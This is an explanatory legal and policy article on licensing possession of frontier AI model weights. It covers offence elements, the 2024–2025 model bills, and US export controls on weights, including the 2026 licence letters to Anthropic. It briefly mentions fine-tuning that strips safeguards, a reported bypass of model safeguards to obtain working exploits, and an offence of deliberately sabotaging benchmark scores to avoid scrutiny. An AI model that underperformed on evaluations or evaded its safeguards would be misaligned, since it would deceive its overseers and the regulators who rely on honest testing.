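# Licences to possess frontier model weights and liability for unlicensed copies

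## Model weights, licences and the parts of a possession offence

A licence to possess frontier model weights would be permission from a public authority to hold a copy of the files that make up a frontier AI model. Anyone who held a copy without a licence could be prosecuted or sued. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and lawmakers usually define the category by the amount of computation used to train a model or by what it can do in tests. No country appears to have a general rule of this kind today, although some existing laws and several proposals come close to parts of it.

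### What weights are and what a copy allows

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the developer stores them as ordinary computer files. Together with the model's code, they determine how the model responds to what a user types.

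The same assessment puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Copying the finished weights avoids that expense and requires only storage space and a connection. Running a large model still takes powerful hardware, so a copy on a laptop may be useless to the laptop's owner.

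Most people who use AI never hold any weights. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them or cut the customer off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before making two of its models available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Customers could not keep running the models themselves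 because they had no copies of the weights. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the restriction (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them. Any company with servers can then run the model and sell access to it, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out, and the developer has no part in the transaction. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that nobody can revoke a download or limit how often a model runs on someone else's hardware.

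A holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of new examples. Fine-tuning alters the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes it as a cheap and easy way to change what a model produces. Some holders use it to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo the protections.

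Distillation slightly blurs the line between holding a model and using it. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be collected over the internet. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A person can therefore gain some of a model's abilities without having its weights, and a rule about weights may or may not cover the student model.

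### Two kinds of licence

The word "licence" has two meanings here, and confusing them is an easy way to break a possession law by accident.

A public licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, like a firearms certificate. A private licence is permission from whoever owns the rights in a work, usually through copyright or contract terms, and it determines only what the owner can object to. Suppose a country requires a licence to possess frontier weights, and a university laboratory there downloads an open-weight model covered by the rule. The developer's terms let the laboratory run, modify and share the model, and the laboratory complies with them. If it never applied to the regulator, its copy is still unlicensed for the purposes of a possession offence, because the developer cannot waive a public requirement.

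Export licences are public too, but they govern sending a controlled item abroad or releasing it to a foreign person. They do not give anyone a general right to hold the item.

### What is law and what is only proposed

No general offence of possessing frontier weights without a licence appears to be in force anywhere. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have approved laws on frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that such rules centre on publishing a safety framework and on assessing and reducing risks, and that nearly all of them also require developers to keep weights secure. That security duty does not require developers to have a licence to possess the weights. The federal scheme that followed a June 2026 executive order is voluntary in form, and the administration reportedly finalised it in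 August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The closest equivalent to a general possession offence is a much narrower British one. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess a program or data made for creating child sexual abuse images. Parliament has passed it, but the official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked "prospective" in August 2026, meaning that it was not yet in force. Wider controls exist only as proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and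 Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit "acquiring" the systems it bans as well as building them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It was still in committee in November. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme in which regulators would approve training, the release of weights and API access, and conclude that Congress would have to legislate first.

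### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers take an offence apart into elements, the facts that someone must establish before a court can convict. Some elements concern conduct and circumstances. For an offence of possessing unlicensed frontier weights, they would be that the defendant held a file, that the file contained a model's weights, that the model met the legal definition of a frontier model, and that no possession licence covered the copy. Others concern the defendant's state of mind. Definitions vary between legal systems, but four terms do most of the work:

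- Intention: the person means to do the act or to bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the fact is true.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a real risk that it is true and unreasonably goes ahead.
- Negligence: the person is unaware, but a reasonable person in the same position would have realised or checked.

An engineer who downloads a model above the legal threshold may have done so knowingly, recklessly or negligently. She knew the model was above the threshold if she had read the developer's figure for its training computation. She was reckless if she suspected it was above the threshold and downloaded it anyway. She was negligent if she never considered the question but any careful engineer in her job would have checked.

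Each element of the offence can require a different state of mind. A legislature could require proof that the defendant knew the file existed and was reckless about the model's size, but require no proof of fault about the missing licence. Lawyers speak of strict liability when at least one element needs no proof of fault. Whether the offence requires knowledge therefore has to be asked about each element separately.

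The prosecution must ordinarily prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, but a statute can shift part of that burden to the defendant. Lawyers call this a reverse burden, and the British offence on image-generators includes one. The prosecution must show that the defendant possessed a thing "made or adapted" for creating the illegal images, where "thing" includes a program or information in electronic form. It does not have to show that the defendant knew what the thing was. A defendant who did not know must prove that, and must also prove that there was no cause to suspect, so honest ignorance is no defence if the person ought to have been suspicious. In effect, the Act punishes something close to negligence, with a maximum sentence of five years.

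There is a separate defence for someone who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The legislation treats ignorance more leniently when an internet company holds the file than when someone else does. A provider that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user supplied it and promptly removes or blocks it on finding out.

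### Four things a holder might not know

A person or company could hold unlicensed frontier weights while being wrong, or simply unaware, about any of these facts:

1. That the file is there. An automatic backup may have copied it, or a former employee may have left it in a company's cloud storage.
2. That the file is a model. Weights are long arrays of numbers, and a file with an uninformative name looks much like any other large block of data.
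3. That the model is above the legal threshold.
4. That the copy is unlicensed. The licence may have lapsed or may cover a different version, or the holder may have taken the developer's terms for a public permit.

The threshold is the fact most peculiar to AI, because the usual legal test depends on how the model was made. Someone who finds a gun can see that it is a gun, but someone who opens a file of weights can work out how many numbers it contains and still not know whether the model meets the test. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advanced systems subject to a pause under the Sanders and Casar bill are those whose training took 10^25 or more operations. A holder must generally rely on the developer or on outside estimates to learn that total, and developers do not always publish enough information. For example, the *International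 AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model and adds that its pre-training costs were not reported.

A test based on a model's abilities would not depend on the developer's records, but it would be harder for the holder to apply. The same bill bans systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", in the words of its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. To be sure that a model falls outside the definition, a holder would have to test it and predict what others could turn it into.

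### Why punish possession before any harm

Most serious crimes involve harm or an attempt to cause it. A possession offence applies earlier, punishing people for having a thing because of the harm that may follow.

One reason to criminalise possession of a model is to close a gap in the law. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the British government's case for its offence, which was that AI-made images of child sexual abuse were already illegal but the fine-tuned models that produced them were not. For frontier weights, the argument depends more on timing. A model that runs on its holder's own machine sends no requests to the developer, so the first outside sign of misuse may be the damage. Punishment afterwards would not repair damage on the scale that American frontier bills address. CSIS finds that they set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50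 to 100 deaths and over $1 billion in losses.

The most common argument for acting early is that nobody can recall published weights. It is a good argument, but it supports controlling release better than it supports punishing holders. Once a developer has published a model, thousands of people in many countries may hold copies, and prosecuting a few of them does not undo the release. The case for a possession offence looks stronger when a model has been stolen or leaked and only a few copies are circulating, because finding each one could still make a difference.

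However, a standard objection to possession offences is that they reach people who have harmed no one and never meant to. This objection is stronger for frontier models than for the British image-generators, which were made or adapted for a criminal use, so that possessing one is some evidence of purpose. Frontier models are general-purpose. A cloud company, a university security group and a would-be attacker may all hold the same weights, and nothing in the file distinguishes one holder from another.

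Defenders of licensing can reply that the permit separates these holders, since the authority can check them in advance and the offence then falls on people who avoided the check. Britain is trying something similar on a small scale. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a minister can permit organisations to possess image-generators for purposes such as testing. But if the wrong lies in avoiding a check, it is less serious than the catastrophe that justified the scheme, and the penalty ought to reflect that. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violations of their bill and compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. However, a person can acquire a copy of model weights through an automatic backup, which is not true of a nuclear weapon.

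## Permits to hold weights, compared with permits to train or release

A law requiring a licence to possess weights would have to specify who may hold them, which weights the licence covers, where and how securely the holder must keep them, how long the licence lasts and how the authority can revoke it. Most American proposals for regulating frontier AI skip these questions because they control training or release and deal with storage through a general duty of security. A campaign group's 2024 model bill is an exception, and it shows most clearly what a permit for weights might involve.

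### Licensing the person, the site or the copy

Suppose a company keeps one frontier model in one data centre. If the licence belongs to the company, it can back up the weights or move them to another building without asking anyone. If the licence belongs to the data centre, the company can make the backup there but needs approval for the move. If each copy has its own licence, the company needs a new licence for the backup too.

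A personal licence costs the least to administer because the authority checks the company once and then largely leaves it alone. But the authority learns little about where the weights are, so investigators who find an unexplained copy have no record to compare it with. A site licence is better suited to preventing theft, since locks, network controls and staff checks apply to a place. Licensing every copy would give the fullest record but would be nearly unworkable, because a company that serves a model to many customers loads the weights onto many machines, and the number of copies may change hourly. The most practical arrangement is probably a licence for a named company to hold a named model at a named site, with all copies there counting as one.

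Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. This approach suits rules about how a company tests its models and manages risk, but it suits a possession rule less well, because the most worrying holder may be a small group with a stolen copy, and such a group would not count as a large developer.

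Model weights still work after a licence to hold them expires or is revoked, so ending the licence achieves little unless holders must also delete or surrender their copies. If the licence has a fixed end date, holders who forget to renew also become unlicensed.

### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a complete bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Washington nonprofit offered it to congressional offices to use in whole or in part, but it never became law. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

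The bill would create a federal agency and sort AI systems by level of concern. Permits would apply to "high-concern" systems, which have at least one capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier. A company would need separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, and would have to reapply after any substantial change to the model.

The weights permit allows its holder to possess only one specific set of weights. Before granting it, officials would consider how dangerous the weights are, how well the applicant can prevent theft, whether it knows its customers' real identities, and whether it will limit access to people with the proper permits. The hardware permit covers a specific collection of machines, so it serves partly as a site licence.

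If officials applied the access condition strictly, weights could pass only from one permit holder to another. Yet the bill does not ban open-weight models. It requires officials to consider the benefits of open development as well as the risks, and to make no automatic decisions. thezvi finds this incoherent, arguing that a high-concern model with public weights would fail most of the bill's own tests for deployment. The weights permit raises the same difficulty, because a developer cannot limit access to permit holders and also let anyone download the file.

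Existing systems are exempt. Otherwise, people who already held weights could become offenders on the day the law took effect. But the exemption also leaves models already in circulation outside the scheme, although this matters less as newer models surpass them.

The exemption does not help a developer whose model moves into the high-concern category later. Under the bill, the developer of a "medium-concern" system would have to test it every month. If the system scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report the result. By then the developer would already have the weights and might have no permit for them. A possession licence that depends on a model's abilities needs a grace period, or it will punish companies for testing honestly.

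### The bill's crimes

The felonies in the 2024 bill carry 10 to 25 years in prison. The misdemeanours carry six months to a year, plus fines. These are the ones that thezvi lists:

| Conduct | State of mind mentioned | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take available steps to comply | None | Felony |
| Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | None | Felony |
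| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Knowledge | Felony |
| Making false statements in an application | Knowledge | Felony |
| Claiming an intention to take safety precautions | Fraud | Felony |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | None | Misdemeanour |
| Disregarding requirements, with a failure as the result | Recklessness | Misdemeanour |
| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowledge | Misdemeanour |
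| Sabotaging a benchmark score to get less scrutiny | Intention | Misdemeanour |

Nothing in this list clearly covers someone who keeps an unlicensed copy but never runs it. "Using" a model suggests running it, and "improving" one suggests further training. The bill may contain a separate possession offence, since thezvi skips some of the enforcement provisions as standard. If it doesn't, a person would need a permit to hold the weights but might not commit a crime by holding them without one.

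A company that applies for a training permit, is refused and trains anyway commits a felony, while a company that never applies may commit only a misdemeanour. This creates an odd incentive not to apply, which thezvi objects to. The same pattern would do more damage in a rule about possession, because a holder who was unsure whether a copy needed a permit would be safer not asking.

One reason to treat the refused applicant more harshly is that a refusal proves the applicant knew the activity was forbidden. A better rule would make that knowledge the test, because someone who knows they need a permit and avoids applying is just as culpable as someone who applies and ignores the refusal. Both are more culpable than someone who never realised that the law applied.

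### The 2025 version

In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new version, the Responsible AI Act. It would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to certify that a frontier system had adequate safeguards. A federal office would then review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Large data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer identity checks.

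The group's announcement of the bill describes permits for deployment but not for holding weights. Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, called the new scheme more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Soon afterwards the group ran out of money and closed, Kraus reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. It had been the best-known sponsor of the weights permit, which no one had yet tried.

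### Schemes that do not license holding

The campaign group ControlAI also wants licences, but for other activities. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three of them for the United States:

- A training licence for developers whose models exceed 10^25 operations.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second.
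- An application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model, and who would have to declare what the products are for.

Someone who stole a set of weights and stored them would breach none of these licences. Holders of the compute licence might catch the thief later, since they must track their hardware and check their customers. The compute licence's threshold of 10^17 operations per second is quite low, since a data centre running at exactly that speed would need just over three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence. Even so, reaching the threshold takes about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their advertised speed. An eight-chip server falls far below that and can run many large models.

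Other proposals concentrate on release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. A rule about deployment can stop a developer from publishing weights, but it does little to stop someone else who has a copy from using it privately.

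The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, relies on registration and reporting. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement that names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It would have to renew the statement every year, and the penalty for not having one on file is $10,000 a day. The Commerce Department would collect the statement and a fee, but it could not refuse a company that files correctly. The statement need not list the copies of a model or where the company keeps them. The bill requires licences for some of the organisations that assess the largest developers, but not for the companies that hold the models. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared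 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Reporting stolen weights

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorised modification or removal of them. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A heavy fine makes sense because a company may prefer to keep a theft quiet.

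New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, while California's SB 53 has deadlines that vary with severity, as CSIS notes. California's law is narrower about theft because it counts the removal of weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. A developer might therefore not have to report a theft until somebody had used the model to hurt people, when a warning would be much less useful.

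All of these duties fall on developers. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, which leaves out a thief, a customer with a copy and a university that downloaded one. CSIS finds that the state laws are similar, although California's failed SB 1047 would have covered companies that provide computing power. Through reporting, the government learns that an unauthorised copy exists, but a reporting duty does not make it an offence to hold that copy. Creating that offence is the main change a possession licence would make.

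### The case for licensing holders

The argument for a possession licence has three premises: that holding the weights is the last stage at which the state can intervene before someone misuses them, that the state can identify the holders, and that licensing those holders makes misuse less likely.

The claim about the last stage is true of only some kinds of misuse. Someone who attacks computer systems with a model on a private server may need nothing else that the state controls, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials. Green-Lowe describes the worry that terrorists could use AI to design a dangerous protein and then order it by post. He supported a bill to develop identity checks for customers who buy synthetic DNA. Those checks apply after a person has obtained the weights, and they also work against someone who never held the weights and got the design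 from a hosted chatbot. Rented computing power is another later checkpoint, because a model too large for the holder's own machines has to run on somebody else's. A possession licence is most useful where the harm is digital and the holder has enough hardware to run the model.

Whether the state can identify holders depends on how they got the weights. It can easily find the developer, and the developer can name the cloud companies and customers to which it gave copies. The 2024 bill would also have considered whether permit applicants knew their customers. However, someone who stole the weights would be unlikely to apply for a permit, and a stored file gives off no signal. In 2025, Green-Lowe pointed out that the US government had no list even of the country's data centres, which are much easier to find than a file. A register of lawful holders would still help in an investigation. If police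 found the weights on a server that was not in the register, they could treat the copy as unlicensed without first working out who had stolen it.

The claim that licensing reduces risk is the hardest to test, since no working scheme exists. The most plausible benefit is better security, because a licence with strict conditions could keep weights out of poorly protected buildings and reduce the number of places from which they could leak. But other rules can achieve much of this without a licence. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish and follow a plan for protecting private weights, and nearly all the rules that CSIS compared already include some such duty. A possession licence adds protection mainly when someone other than the developer holds the weights, such as a cloud company or a corporate customer with its own copy.

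Requiring a permit to hold weights would also give prosecutors a charge to bring against people who acquire a stolen copy after the theft. Breaking into a developer's servers is already a crime in most countries, but proving that a later holder took part in the break-in could be difficult. How much the charge deters people depends on the chance of discovery, which is low for someone who stores the file offline and never runs it.

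These points support a narrow licence better than a general one. The case for licensing possession is reasonably good when a developer shares private weights with a limited number of organisations, because the authority can identify the holders and inspect their security, but it is poor when the weights are already public.

### Delay, discretion and established companies

Under the 2024 bill, a panel of three officials would have 60 days to decide each application, and thezvi notes that the drafters foresaw that the agency might miss the deadline. A company that had to obtain its four permits one after another would wait 240 days if each took the full 60. It would be hard to leave the weights permit until after the training permit, because training produces weights from the beginning. Unless the authority granted the two together, a company could break the law by starting to train.

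Green-Lowe responds to the general worry about delay by arguing that three extra weeks of testing are very unlikely to decide a race between the United States and China, and that security standards would slow the flow of American technology to China in any case. This answers the complaint about a short test before release. It is less convincing for a scheme where every substantial change needs a new permit, or for a security team that urgently needs a copy of a leaked model to study.

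Official discretion is a more serious problem. The 2024 bill would let officials score an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, so a company could meet every written requirement and still not be entitled to a permit. thezvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, worries that a government could use this discretion to shut out newcomers or people it dislikes. He also disliked a provision that would let the agency take a rule Congress had rejected, change one threshold or consequence by 20%, and treat the result as a new rule.

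He still sees a case for some discretion. A company can satisfy a fixed checklist while ignoring its purpose, and a law that guarded against this without discretion would have to be stricter with everyone. A government may also act without restraint when there is no licensing law. According to ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" that August. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would probably protect applicants better, provided that reputation was not among the criteria.

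Licensing may also favour companies that are already large, because they can afford lawyers and have a record to show. A now-defunct bipartisan Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, included a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The Center for AI Policy's own 2024 bill tried to address the problem with fee exemptions for research and open-source work and support for small businesses. That bill also barred the agency's senior staff from owning AI shares or having worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years.

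The $1 billion floor in the 2025 version protects small developers more directly, but a similar floor would do little for small holders under a possession licence. A university laboratory may spend almost nothing on training and still want to study a model that cost billions. A possession rule would require it to apply for a permit and meet the security conditions, much as a large company would. The 2024 bill had a fast track with a form of less than two pages, but the drafters meant it for specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection. A laboratory that wanted a copy of a general-purpose frontier model would probably not qualify.

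## Export licences for weights

For 22 months, US law contained a licensing rule specifically for the weights of the most capable AI models. A company needed a licence to send these weights abroad but not to keep them. The government never enforced the rule and withdrew it in November 2026. While the rule was in place, the Commerce Department used other export powers to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

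### Sending weights and keeping them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes a controlled item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country. Any of these can require a licence, and a wilful breach of the regulations is a crime. But a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there needs no export licence, however powerful the model is. An American who steals a copy and stores it in Texas doesn't need one either, although the theft breaks other laws.

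If a laboratory in California gives a foreign employee controlled technology, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's own country, called a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the United States. The laboratory therefore has to know the nationality of everyone who can access the technology, much as it would under a possession licence that named the permitted holders. However, the laboratory needs the export licence because it is releasing the technology, and the employee does not apply for permission to hold it.

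Controls on in-country transfers come closer to regulating possession, because a change of purpose can count as a transfer even if the item stays where it is. A November 2026 rule on advanced chips relies on this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a foreign data centre needs authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. This is probably the closest that American export law has come to licensing the holders of AI technology, but it covers chips, not weights, and applies only if the data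 centre serves these companies.

The regulations also prohibit anyone who knows that an item was exported unlawfully from buying, storing, using or transferring it (General Prohibition Ten). "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no protection. If a thief sent controlled weights to Brazil without the required licence, an engineer there who knew how they had arrived would break the American rule by keeping them on her server. For stolen weights, this would work much like a possession offence that requires knowledge. But it depends on a breach of export law, so it would not cover a stolen copy that never left the United States and that nobody planned to export.

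### The control of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The bureau reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model for a rival to reproduce, and that a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. A single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities.

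The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau thought controlling weights below that level would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. The rule illustrated the arithmetic with a very simple network. For each piece of training data, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to calculate how the weights should change. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

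Developers could not easily avoid the threshold through distillation. If more than 10% of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that had generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. These additions could push a small student model over the threshold.

Published weights were exempt, however much computation was used to train them. The bureau knew of no published model at the time that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now. Requiring a licence to publish would also have raised free-speech objections. But the exemption meant that a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a company in Brazil could avoid the requirement by publishing them.

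The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have much reason to steal them. Officials or the exporter would estimate how many operations it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods, and a closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. This threshold could rise as better open models appeared, but it was not supposed to fall when training methods improved. Exporters could classify their own models from official guidance or ask the bureau to do it.

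The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its ability. A company with an unusually efficient secret method might therefore be exempt even if its model was better than any published one, while a company that wasted computation might need a licence for a model worse than one anybody could download.

A developer who fine-tuned a published model could export the result if the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a training total, whichever was higher. It is unclear which total this means, because the text refers to "Note 2", which could be the note on counting a model's own training or the note on matching the best published model. The introduction to the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the control itself gives 2.5 × 10^25.

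Foreign companies could need an American licence for weights they had trained in their own countries. The control applied if they had used certain chips or servers subject to US export rules, and it still applied after further training on other hardware. The bureau thought nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

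If a transfer needed a licence, the bureau would presume that it should refuse one. There was an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could usually receive weights without a licence, even at sites in most other countries, if they stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. This condition resembles a site licence, because it depends on where and how the recipient keeps the files. But it applied only to weights received under the exception, so an American company that kept its own weights on a badly protected server in the United States did not have to meet it.

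The rule exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the listed places. An American laboratory could therefore give controlled weights to a Chinese researcher on its staff without a licence.

A foreign group could also obtain weights inside the United States without an export licence. For example, an American cloud company might train a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian group and give it the weights there. The bureau treated this as a warning sign and told the company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the company should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the subsidiary kept the weights in the country, it needed no permission to hold them.

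### One model through the tests

Suppose a company headquartered in Singapore trains a model called Heron in a local data centre, using chips subject to US rules. Heron has 400 billion weights, and the company trains it on 50 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 400 billion by 50 trillion gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so Heron is above the threshold.

The company has not published Heron or built it from a published model. Suppose official guidance puts the cost of matching the best published model at 8 × 10^25 operations. Heron took more than that, so the exemption for weaker closed models does not apply either. The chips bring it under American law although the company trained it in Singapore, which is not one of the 18 partners. If the government had enforced the 2025 rule, it would have applied to Heron like this:

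| What the company does with Heron | Licence under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on its own servers in Singapore | Not needed |
| Gives a copy to another Singaporean company | Needed, and the bureau would presume refusal |
| Sends a copy to its own data centre in Brazil | Needed, and the bureau would presume refusal |
| Sends a copy to a German company in Germany | Not needed if the storage site meets the security standards |
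| Lets customers in Brazil use the model through an API | Not needed |
| Publishes the weights | Not needed |

If somebody published a better model and the official estimate rose to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, Heron would become exempt even though its file had not changed. The company could then send it to Brazil.

The company could also have started from a published model. If that model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train and the company had added 2 × 10^25, the total would have reached the threshold exactly, but the exemption for modest fine-tuning would have applied. If the company had added 4 × 10^25, it would have needed a licence under either reading of the 25% test.

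### The rule's withdrawal

Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office that serves Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not finished rescinding it.

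The export control on model weights formally ended on November 19, 2026, when the new rule on chips took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also removed the provision on foreign-made weights and the licence exception for companies from partner countries. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so parts of it may still change.

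### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic, which was not published. The letter required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

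An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could get the models to find unknown security flaws in software and write working code to exploit them.

The letter cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, it can tell a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not rely on ECCN 4E091, which was still formally in force. That entry would have helped little, because it did not cover API access and exempted the foreign staff of American companies.

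Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everybody. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter included no exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Access to both models returned on July 1.

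By then Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Whether access is an export

When someone in Canada uses a model on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the question and answer cross the border. The June 12 letter nevertheless treated this kind of access as a release of controlled technology.

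The bureau's earlier guidance supports the opposite view. Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out, and the industry had relied on them for years.

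Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, according to WilmerHale, but the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. That request makes it awkward for the bureau to act as if it already had the power. The bill might only clarify an existing power, but the old opinions make that explanation less convincing.

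It is also unclear what the department thinks it is controlling. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were necessary, and that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

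The government has a better argument if its concern is what the models produce. The control list already includes technology for developing some kinds of intrusion software. If a foreign user asks for a working attack program and receives one, the answer itself may be a controlled export, wherever the weights are. The reported safeguard problem is also some evidence for the claim of an unacceptable risk. But this argument supports restricting dangerous outputs or particular users much more strongly than it supports requiring a licence for every foreigner, including a Canadian who wants help with a contract. The section on military intelligence concerns specific countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use for a worldwide requirement unprecedented.

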